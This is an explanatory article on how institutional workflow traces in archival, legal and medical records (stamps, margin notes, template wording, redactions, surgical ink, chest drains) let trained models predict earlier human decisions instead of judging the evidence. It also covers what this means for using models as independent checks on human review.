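# Traces of human workflows in archival data and their effect on AI oversight

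## What workflow traces are and how they reach a model

A workflow trace is anything that an institution's processing leaves in a record, as distinct from what the record is about. Examples include clerks' stamps, reviewers' notes in the margins, dates and standard wording added by software, and lines that officials black out before release. A model with access to these traces can sometimes work out what people already decided about a case and return that decision without judging the case itself.

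Take an invented example, the scanned file of a claim for disability benefit. The first page carries a stamp, "REVIEWED 14 MAR". Beside the second paragraph someone has pencilled "cf. 2019 claim". Near the end comes a paragraph about the right to appeal, in wording that the office uses in hundreds of letters, and on the last page a black bar covers one line. None of this describes the claimant's health, but it shows a good deal about the people who handled the file:

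- The stamp shows that the file reached a reviewer, and when. It doesn't show what the reviewer concluded or how carefully they read. But in an office that stamps only the files it passes, the stamp amounts to an approval.
- The pencil note shows that a reader looked up an earlier claim and thought the comparison worth recording, which probably means that something in the file gave them pause.
- If the office puts the appeal paragraph only into refusals, anyone who knows the habit can tell the outcome without reading the decision.
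- The black bar shows that someone prepared the page for an outside reader and judged that this reader should not see the line. Its length also limits how much text can be underneath.

The appeal paragraph is template text, standard wording that a form, office or software system inserts into many records. The bar is a redaction, the removal or covering of part of a record before release. Each mark's provenance is the documented history of who made it, when, and why.

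Suppose a developer trains a model on such files to predict whether a claimant qualifies. The label, which is the answer the developer trains the model to give for each record, would almost certainly be the office's past decision, since nobody has a better answer. The appeal paragraph predicts that label nearly perfectly, so the model can score well by detecting the paragraph and ignoring the medical evidence. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the available data but is not what the model is meant to judge by. Relying on the paragraph is also a case of leakage, the use of information in training or testing that would not exist when the model has to decide. The model would have to decide a new claim before anyone had written the letter that contains the paragraph.

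Whether a trace is harmful depends on the model's task. For example, a model that sorts files into reviewed and unreviewed should use the review stamp.

This subject has no agreed name and no literature of its own. The evidence comes from medical AI, legal text analysis, archives and declassification, the fine-tuning of language models, and studies of AI judges (language models that score, approve or flag the work of people or other models). Researchers in these fields mostly don't cite one another, and a finding about chest X-rays does not necessarily hold for court files.

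### Deliberate marks and by-products

People put some traces into a record on purpose, as when a clerk stamps a file to show the next person its status. Other traces are by-products of the work. A database automatically logs the time of every entry, and a field stays blank because nobody asked the question.

Archivists call some of these traces annotations. InterPARES, a research project on preserving electronic records, defines an annotation as "an addition made to a record after it has been created". The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry for *annotation* quotes the project's division of annotations into three groups. Some are made as part of executing the record, like the date and time a mail system adds to an email when it is sent. Some come from handling the business at hand, like comments on the face of the document. The rest serve records management, like file numbers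 and cross-references. The groups are based on the stage at which a mark was added, so they can include both deliberate marks and by-products. "Workflow trace" is a wider term that also covers a blank field, which isn't an annotation because nobody added anything.

The difference matters to anyone who has to find the traces later. An auditor can usually ask an office for its rule on stamps, but has to work out what a blank field means from how people worked, because nobody wrote a rule for it. Template text falls in between. The clerk inserts the appeal paragraph to inform one claimant, but it also reveals the outcome to anyone who compares a thousand letters.

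Real files are messier than the invented one. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025), a study of scanned archive pages, describes official stamps that appear at arbitrary places on the page, are often small forms themselves, and are sometimes very faint. It also describes margin notes whose relevance to the main text is hard to judge.

### Two routes to a model

Traces reach a model through its training data, or through the records that someone gives it to work on.

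Training on institutional holdings is already common. Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative released a dataset of 983,004 digitised library volumes in 2025, and its report, *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), acknowledges unrestricted gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) names several language models that have used the dataset since. One is TypewriterLM, a model of pre-1913 English that drew 97.7% of its training text from the collection. Another is K2-V2, a reasoning model whose developers used the books as a source of long documents. Because the collection consists of bound volumes, its workflow traces are mostly mild ones, such as running headers and page numbers, but case files could reach models the same way.

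Training uses a trace differently depending on the kind of model. A classifier learns to connect the contents of a record with a separate label. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so it learns both to predict a standard paragraph in its training data and to use that paragraph to predict whatever usually follows. Either way, the effect ends up in the model's parameters, where nobody can identify the page it came from.

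The other route requires no training on the records. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* (Finn and Khosrowi, 2026) describes assistants that major archives increasingly use to help people search and analyse their contents. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant material in an index of the archive and passes it to an existing language model, which composes an answer. Finn and Khosrowi worry mainly that users will mistake these answers for finished history, and they want archives to describe the tools' intended use more carefully. If the retrieved text includes a stamp or a reviewer's comment, the model receives that too, and it can make use of the word "reviewed" without having been trained on that archive. The routes can also combine, as when a model learns an office's habits in training and later receives a new file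 with that office's stamp.

Traces in the records a model works on matter most when the model's job is to check other work. Suppose a human reviewer misses 10% of faulty files, and a model added as a second check would also miss 10% if it judged each file for itself. If their misses are independent, 1% of faulty files get past both. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a model may well miss the same files a person does. If the model instead accepts every file marked with the reviewer's approval, 10% get past, the same as with no second check. If it defers to the reviewer half the time and judges for itself otherwise, the share is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5%.

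The usual way of evaluating such a checker would not expose the problem. If the reviewer's decisions are also treated as the correct answers, a model that copies them gets a perfect score.

### Evidence to archivists, noise to engineers

Archivists' methods for reading workflow traces come from diplomatics, the study of the form of documents. Its practitioners used materials, seals and handwriting to date medieval documents and test whether they were genuine. Duranti (1991), in *Diplomatics*, extended the method to modern administrative records. In her account, annotations show more clearly than any other external feature how a document came about, what part it played in a procedure and who has kept it since. Her examples include initials and check marks beside the text, dates of hearings, notes of transmission to other offices, and the words "Urgent" and "Bring forward". She also treats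 office stamps, erasures, corrections and formulaic wording as evidence.

Duranti also remarks that one can examine such external features "without reading the document". An archivist can learn a lot about a procedure that way. But this is a danger for a model that is supposed to judge the contents, because it can rely on these features and ignore the contents, and training tends to favour the easier signal.

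Engineers who prepare scanned documents for machine learning mostly want to remove or ignore these marks. *HANS* (2026), a dataset of handwritten exam answers for research on automated grading, gives every pixel of an erasure or strikethrough the same label, "noise". *BullingerDB* (Peer, Scius-Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) prepares nearly 21,000 pages of sixteenth-century letters for handwriting recognition. It treats the archive's reference marks as scanning artifacts to ignore, and it suppresses marginal notes because the transcriptions used for training don't include them. *Page image classifier fine-tuned on century-spanning archives of scanned documents* (2026) has a more selective rule, under which the classifier may ignore minor notes at the edge of a page but prominent handwriting should influence the result.

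These choices are sensible for their tasks, since a program that transcribes a letter doesn't need a shelf mark. Some engineers do recognize the drawback. Lowry-Duda and colleagues prefer to label the material around a book's main text so that users can decide what to keep. They still delete page numbers and running headers and footers as "recurring noise", though they grant that these have navigational and bibliographic value. The unmodified text remains available in the earlier release.

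The same habit causes problems when people apply it to records of decisions. In statistics, noise is variation unrelated to the quantity of interest, but a reviewer's mark is often closely tied to the outcome, because people mark files in response to what they find in them. Successful cleaning removes the shortcut, along with the evidence anyone would need to discover how the office had handled the case. It is worse if some marks remain in a dataset that its users believe to be clean. A rule based on prominence could easily leave such marks behind, since two small initials in a corner may be enough to indicate the whole decision.

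### Archival lessons and the missing principle

The best-known attempt to bring archivists and machine learning researchers together is *Lessons from Archives* (2019), by Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru. They argue that many ethical problems in machine learning begin with how people collect and annotate data, and that the field neglects this work. Archives have done such work for much longer, with trained staff and written procedures, so Jo and Gebru look to them for guidance on consent, power, inclusivity, transparency, and ethics and privacy. They want data collection to become a specialty with its own institutions and proper records of how people collected the data.

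Provenance is mentioned only in passing. Archivists objected to this because they consider provenance the basis for the rest of their practice. They group records by the office or person that created them, rather than by subject as a library would. They also try to keep the creator's filing order, because part of a record's meaning comes from the records around it. Many archivists now include later handlers in a record's provenance too. For a fur trader's birchbark journal of 1802–03, these include the family who kept it and the editors and translators who helped turn it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

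Machine-learning researchers also use the word "provenance", but usually in a narrower sense that covers where a dataset came from, who holds the rights and under what licence others may use it. Those facts are useful, but they would not help with the benefit file, because a dataset's documentation could correctly name the agency, the year and the licence and still omit that the agency put its appeal paragraph only into refusals. Catching a workflow trace requires the provenance of the individual mark, in this case the appeal paragraph.

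The exchange has since widened. *Archives as Data and Data as Archives*, by the archival scholar Maemura, considers how the properties that set archives apart from other collections (authenticity, interrelatedness, provenance and uniqueness) also apply to the datasets behind AI models. The introduction to *AI and Archives*, a special journal issue from Cambridge University Press, cautiously refers to an "archival turn" in AI research. Pejathaya (2026), in *New Open-Access Article*, summarises an argument by Frances Corry of the University of Pittsburgh that documentation practices developed for training data could also help archives tell users the story behind a collection. This work is largely conceptual. It gives good reasons to record who made a mark and why, but does not measure how leaving out this information affects a model.

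### Catalogue descriptions as annotations

Bell and Bunn (2022), writing from the UK National Archives in *Dark archives or a dark age for reasoning over archives?*, reject the idea that marks such as stamps can always be separated from a record to leave raw material. They argue that by the time anyone reads an archive, it is already the result of many acts of interpretation, including those of the archivists who arranged and described it.

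The catalogue is the clearest example of this, because an entry looks like plain information about a record, but the institution wrote all of it. Havens, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, studied 11,888 descriptions from the University of Edinburgh's archival catalogue. Five people had labelled the text for gendered and gender-biased language, and the researchers trained classifiers on the combined labels. One entry describes Susan Binnie Anderson, a doctor born in 1898. The cataloguer wrote that she found it hard to keep her career going as a young married woman with two children, and that she twice tried to return to full-time medicine, "but this just wasn't to be". None of the words are derogatory, but the cataloguer has offered an explanation of her life, and a model trained on the entry would learn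 that explanation along with the facts.

The coders often disagreed about what counted as a stereotype or as an omission of someone's identity or contribution. Their average agreement on those two categories was 0.43 on the F1 scale, which combines precision and recall and where 1 is a perfect match. The classifiers scored about 0.75 to 0.76 against the coders' combined labels. Labels made this way can only train a classifier to reproduce the merged human judgements, so the higher scores don't show that the classifiers recognise bias better than people do.

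The researchers then held a two-hour workshop with ten of the university's archivists, curators and other heritage staff. One participant pointed out that members of the public treat the catalogue as a neutral factual resource. Another said that staff had probably inherited the wording of many titles, and wanted a way to isolate language that an archivist had written recently. Institutions short of time sometimes quote a collector's descriptions when they take in a collection, so that people can find it. But the group did not want the old wording deleted. A bare "Mrs." had led one of them to identify a woman in a painting, whose money had helped to build the couple's art collection.

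They asked instead for dates. Current cataloguing systems do not keep a description's version history, so each revision overwrites the previous text. The study covers one catalogue and staff from one university, and it did not test whether a model trained on such text reproduces the cataloguers' judgements. It does show that even the institution's own staff can struggle to tell which words in an entry came from the collector, which from an earlier archivist, and which from a colleague last year.

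## How a trace comes to stand for an earlier decision

A trace can stand in for a decision because both come from the same judgment. Each case has facts to be judged, such as whether a claimant qualifies or a file has a defect. Someone examines the case and forms a judgment about those facts. The judgment prompts an action, like stamping the file or ordering a test, and the action leaves a trace. The same judgment often supplies the label.

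So a trace carries information about the case at second hand. How much it carries depends on how good the judgment was and how consistently people acted on it. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, write this as a product. Their subject is medical prediction, but the formula fits an office that checks files for defects:

P(mark | defect) − P(mark | no defect) = (q₁ − q₀) × (b₁ − b₀)

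Here b₁ and b₀ are the shares of defective and sound files that reviewers suspect, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of suspected and unsuspected files that get the mark. If reviewers suspect 80% of defective files and 10% of sound ones, and stamp exactly the files they suspect, the stamp is 70 percentage points more common on defective files. If they forget to stamp half of the files they suspect, the gap falls to 35 points. If a clerk stamps everything on arrival, q₁ equals q₀ and the gap is zero, so the stamp can't be used to tell defective files from sound ones.

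The formula assumes that, given the rest of the file, the mark depends on the defect only through the reviewer's judgment. Data alone cannot confirm this. Yang and colleagues construct two mechanisms that produce identical datasets. In one, a clinician recognises the problem and acts on it. In the other, a routine process responds directly to the patient's condition, independently of the clinician's opinion. Training on either dataset would produce the same model, so someone has to find out how the mark was made to know whether the model relies on a person's judgment.

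### Why training does not separate the trace from the substance

Developers usually train predictive models by empirical risk minimisation, which means looking for the model with the smallest average error on the training records. If record i has contents xᵢ and label yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, training searches for the model f that minimises

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

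This expression does not account for why a feature correlates with the label, so a given correct prediction lowers the average by the same amount whether it is based on the stamp or on the evidence.

Suppose an office has 1,000 files, and a thorough audit finds that 200 have a defect. Reviewers had already stamped 160 of those as suspect, along with 80 of the 800 files without a defect. One model flags only the stamped files. Another reads the contents, finds 150 of the defective files and correctly clears 680 of the others.

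| | Stamp model | Content model |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 200 | 160 | 150 |
| Sound files cleared, of 800 | 720 | 680 |
| Accuracy on these files | 88% | 83% |
| Accuracy on similar new files without stamps | 80% | 83% |
| Defects found in 1,000 such new files | 0 | 150 |
| Accuracy if the label is the reviewers' decision | 100% | about 75% |

The stamp model scores higher on the original files. On new files that nobody has reviewed, it classifies every file as sound. It therefore misses every defect but is still 80% accurate, because 80% of the files are sound. Someone who looked only at accuracy might attribute the drop to the usual decline on new data.

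The last row is worse because it uses the reviewers' decisions as labels, which makes the stamp model's score perfect by construction. The content model's score depends on how its errors overlap with the reviewers'. If the errors are independent, the content model agrees with the reviewers on 754 files, so the only model that uses the files' contents appears less accurate.

Training would normally produce a mixture of the two models, which is not necessarily safer than the stamp model alone. Under the same assumption of independent errors, the most accurate way to combine the stamp with the content model's verdict is to report a defect only when both indicate one. This rule is right on 908 of the original files, or 90.8%. On new files without stamps, it misses every defect, as the stamp model does, even though it also reads the contents.

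Yang and colleagues prove in general that, as in these examples, adding a trace to a model's inputs can improve the best achievable prediction of the outcome even though the model's output adds nothing to what the earlier judgment and the other inputs already contained. They also show that if the trace improves the best achievable score by some amount, any model that falls short of the optimum by less than that amount must be using the trace. The result is for logarithmic loss, but the idea also applies to the files. If 83% is the best anyone can do from the contents, a model that scores 88% is using something besides the contents.

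Training also seems to favour simple features over more predictive ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks on data with a simple feature that could predict the label 95% of the time and several complex features that could each predict it perfectly. The networks reached about 95% accuracy. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, so the networks had not used the complex features at all. The same kind of network could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed.

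The researchers found the same pattern in composite images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The networks relied only on the digit, even though one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

A stamp is probably simpler in this sense than an assessment of medical evidence, but this extrapolates from artificial data. The preference for simpler features can also change. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing a network's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, can steer the network toward other features, although this did not completely prevent shortcut learning.

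More data can help too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus corrections for the rule's mistakes. With few records, a short rule gives the shortest description. As records accumulate, a short rule needs more corrections, and eventually a longer, more accurate rule gives a shorter description overall. Networks followed this pattern on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark. In the office example, the stamp disagrees with the audit's findings in 120 of every 1,000 files, so a model trained on those findings should learn more than the stamp if it has enough files. If the labels are the reviewers' own decisions, the stamp matches every label, and on this account no amount of data would lead the model to use the rest of the file.

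### Four problems and one check

Yang and colleagues distinguish four problems that people tend to call leakage, and the usual check for leakage detects only one of them. The table applies these distinctions to the benefit office from the previous section.

| Problem | Example | Does a leakage check catch it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information arrives too late | The appeal paragraph, written after the decision | Yes | Use only what was visible when the model had to decide |
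| Information arrives in time but depends on someone's judgment | A reviewer's stamp already on the file | No | Test the model at the stage where people will use it |
| The label is itself a judgment | "Qualifies" means that the office said yes | No | State what the label records, and seek an independent answer |
| Action on the judgment changes the outcome | Staff arrange early help, and the claimant recovers | No | State that the prediction assumes the existing handling |

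A leakage check reconstructs the record as it stood when the model had to make its prediction and discards anything added later. It removes the appeal paragraph, which had not yet been written, but keeps the stamp because it was already on the page. The stamp's date doesn't show whose judgment it expresses. Checking the inputs' dates also can't detect problems with what the label means or with what people did next. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, describes software that automatically blocks several kinds of leakage, and acknowledges that it cannot detect a feature that encodes the answer under another name.

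#### Inputs that depend on judgment

A model that relies on someone's judgment can appear to have foresight. Suppose a doctor suspects a complication at 9:00 and orders a test. At 10:00 a model reads the order and raises an alert, using only information already available at that time. The complication occurs at 16:00, six hours after the alert but seven hours after the doctor suspected it. If the doctor is always right, the model's AUROC is 1. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.) Yang and colleagues use a similar example to show that an alert can predict perfectly, with a long lead time, and still tell the staff nothing new.

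Hospital data suggest that traces of clinicians' decisions can strongly predict patient outcomes. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data generated by clinicians' actions. Using charges from the first day in hospital, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to published results for models that used full medical records. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model with full records does more than repeat clinicians' judgments, though this result doesn't prove that such models only repeat them. Some sepsis models also score much worse when evaluators exclude predictions made after treatment planning had begun.

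#### Labels that are judgments

When a label records a decision, a model learns to predict that decision. Declassification labels, for example, record what officials chose to withhold. Extra information can then make the model worse at the task people care about, even as its measured performance improves.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows how arrest records can reflect policing as well as offending. Courts want to estimate whether someone will commit another offence, but the available label is whether the police arrested that person again. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same number of arrests.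 They are still more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting offences.

The paper shows that dropping a feature will generally improve predictions of the true outcome if, given the other features, that feature correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The simplest proof assumes that the feature enters the model linearly. This condition is hard to check because the true outcome is usually missing from the data. The paper's test on 25,918 felony arrests had to simulate the later offences, so it shows what follows from various assumptions about crime, but not which assumption is right.

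*Judging facts, judging norms* criticises the opposite mismatch, in which developers train a model on labels of factual features and then use it to judge whether someone broke a rule. If the aim is to reproduce a judgment, a label that records that judgment is the right one.

### How asthma came to look protective

The best-known example of an action that changes the outcome comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one system in the project, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

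In the data, patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project's goal was to use the prediction to decide who should receive hospital care. A model that sent asthmatic patients home because of their high survival rate would have denied them the treatment that produced it.

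Asthma is a fact about the patient, so it isn't a workflow trace. The doctors' decision influenced the model through the outcome, which recorded what happened to asthmatic patients after intensive treatment. The model would learn the same rule even if an engineer removed every order, stamp and timestamp from its inputs. The label was also accurate, since nobody had to judge whether a patient had died.

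The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. But the researchers decided against using the networks on patients because, although they knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the networks might have learned to predict a lower risk for them. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

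Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Their model adds up a separate, visible risk curve for each feature, plus a few pairs of features. It found the asthma pattern again, and also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. Test accuracy would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same care and the rule predicted their survival correctly. Their remedy is to delete the curve or have an expert redraw it. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) advised developers to leave suspicious features in during training, so that people can see what the model does with them, and to edit the model afterwards.

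### Outcomes that nobody recorded

In the pneumonia data, an earlier decision changed the outcome. A decision can also determine whether there is an outcome to learn from. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge grants release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem, in which outcome labels exist only for cases that people selected. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists studies of the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit, financial audits and content moderation.

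D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a gap in the records of a company that made small loans, which D'Amour advised as a graduate student. If a model recommended refusing a loan that a loan officer had granted, the repayment record showed which was right, but if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have granted, there was no repayment record because the loan had never been made.

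Evaluators can still put limits on the difference between the model's error rate and the officers'. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, officers refused 100 whom the model would have accepted. Anywhere from none to all of those 100 would have repaid. The model was right about those who would have repaid, and the officers were right about the rest, so the difference between the error rates could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial of two human decision processes, such as officers working under different rules, can narrow such a range because each process reveals some outcomes that the other would have hidden.

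A model trained on selected cases can do worse than chance on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) to detect blocked or narrowed heart arteries. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test, which they order for few patients. The researchers trained three models on tested patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. The models did well on other tested patients, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. For untested patients, the researchers compared the models' scores with deaths and other serious cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, meaning that patients the models rated as higher risk tended to do better.

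Doctors' reasons for ordering the test explain this pattern. An alarming ECG may be reason enough, but a patient with a normal ECG gets the test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood result. That worry is often justified, so among tested patients a normal ECG can accompany disease that the ECG doesn't show. The model's data doesn't include the doctor's reasons, so the model learns to associate a normal ECG with disease. The association disappears among untested patients because their doctors had no such reasons to test them.

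The two AUROC ranges measure different outcomes, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret, but the reversal is better supported. On the same untested patients and the same 30-day outcome, models trained to detect heart attacks, including types that show clearly on an ECG, had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true probabilities, a model that estimated risk perfectly among tested patients had an AUROC of only 0.38 among untested ones. Reweighting the tested patients prevented this only when it used the full probability of being tested, not the ECG signal alone, and that probability depends on information the model lacks.

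This is an unusually hidden way for a decision to get into a model. The trace is the patient's presence in the training data, so the inputs need not contain any mark of the decision.

### When it is legitimate to use a trace

A model can legitimately rely on traces for some purposes. In his slides, Caruana calls the unedited pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose that care.

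The stamp can support a claim that the model predicts reviewers' decisions, but a claim that it finds defects before review must be tested on files that no reviewer has touched. For hospitals, Yang and colleagues similarly recommend choosing an observable sign that staff have recognised a problem, such as the first relevant test order, and evaluating the model only on data from before that sign. They caution that staff may have suspected the problem earlier without recording it.

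Even when a model uses a trace legitimately, its accuracy depends on the people who left the trace. Yang and colleagues work through a case in which one group of clinicians judges correctly 90% of the time and another 60%. A model trained equally on both groups follows whatever action the clinicians take, so it is right 90% of the time with the first group and 60% with the second. Both groups take the action equally often, so a hospital that monitored only the action's frequency would not detect the difference in accuracy.

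A second check on human work is the hardest case, because the stamp is available in time but using it still defeats the purpose of the check. In the office example, reviewers missed 40 of the 200 defects. If the content model's errors are independent of the reviewers', it finds 30 of those 40 but also wrongly flags 108 sound files that the reviewers had passed. The stamp model and the combined rule find none of the 40, even though the combined rule had the highest accuracy of the three.

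## Stamps, pen lines, labels and devices in images

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to let out the air trapped around a collapsed lung. On an X-ray it appears as a bright line across the chest, and it shows that someone has already diagnosed the collapse and begun treating it. The collapse itself may be visible only as a faint edge, so a model meant to detect collapsed lungs can do quite well by detecting the tube.

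Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the whole picture. Each filter responds to a simple pattern such as a line. Later layers combine the responses into more complex features, and the last layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of those features. These networks easily detect marks that people leave on images. The marks usually have high contrast, so filters respond to them strongly. They also look much the same every time, so a few features are enough to detect them, while a disease can look different in every patient. If a mark correlates with the label, training gives weight to the features that detect it.

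A drain can be very easy to detect. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed a drain detector and trained it for 30 minutes on one graphics card. The detector found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. But the detector in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUROC of only 0.84 on a test set of 60 images from another collection. Developers tend to shrink X-rays before training, often to 224 by 224 pixels, which can erase subtle signs of disease but leave a large mark intact.

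Marks of diagnosis show that someone suspected or found a disease, and marks of treatment show that someone acted on it. Marks of place show only where an image came from, which helps a model predict the disease if it is more common in some places than others.

### Marks of place

The best-known mark of an image's origin is in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, including horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom left corner, which went unnoticed for almost a decade. The photographer or publisher had added the tag to show who owned the picture, and the benchmark's creators had apparently taken many of their horse pictures from that source.

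In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two models with heatmaps, which divide a model's score among the pixels of an image. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.) One model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches in each area of the picture, and the other was a deep neural network. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%, but the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the tag.

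When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer detected the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model detected a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network, which had already learned about animals from a much larger collection. But the deep network had learned to treat plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane, because software had padded the images to make them square and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue.

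An X-ray can also carry a sign of the hospital where it was taken. Radiology technicians put a small metal token in the corner of the image to show left and right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In this data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's.

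A network trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The combined score was higher because AUROC is based on ranking pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs here, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a trace-only baseline, a simple model that uses only the suspected trace. It ranked the X-rays by hospital alone and had an AUROC of 0.861.

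At a third site, in Indiana, the network's AUROC was 0.815, about as good as its performance within either of the original hospitals. The drop from 0.931 came mainly from losing the advantage of comparing patients across hospitals.

The researchers also built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

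| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was more predictive of the label, the network did better in internal tests but appears to have done worse in Indiana. That decline would mean the network partly relied on the hospital instead of learning about the disease. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise.

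A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, and covering the tokens would not have prevented this. In a typical NIH image, nearly three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, possibly because of differences in equipment or image compression.

Marks that show where an X-ray was taken often reflect a decision about where the patient should go. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish ward X-rays from emergency department ones with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text.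 The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. A hospital that builds a model only for its own use can therefore have the same problem.

### A mark of diagnosis

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler and colleagues, 2019) tested how this ink affected a network that was approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 moles, including 23 melanomas, with and without ink. This gave them matched pairs of images that differed only in whether the trace was present.

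Without ink, the network found 22 of the 23 melanomas and wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles. With ink, it found all 23 melanomas but wrongly flagged 58 benign moles. The AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, leaving much of their ranking unchanged. But a clinic using a fixed cut-off would have had more than three times as many false alarms.

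When the researchers cropped the images to remove the ink, the network still flagged only 3 benign moles. That is fewer than in the original unmarked photographs, so the ink was probably not the only thing around the moles that misled the network. The researchers suspect that melanomas in the training images had ink more often than benign moles did.

If that explanation is right, the network had learned to detect signs that a surgeon found a mole suspicious. If a doctor inked a mole and then photographed it for a second opinion, the ink would raise the network's score, and the doctor might mistake the higher score for independent confirmation of their suspicion.

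### A mark of treatment

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found the problem with chest drains by looking at the mistakes of a model, a reproduction of a well-known network for reading NIH's X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set.

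In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lung cases had a chest drain. The model's overall AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, in line with the published result, but it was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. Patients without drains most need a diagnosis, because an untreated collapse can be life-threatening and a treated one is usually benign.

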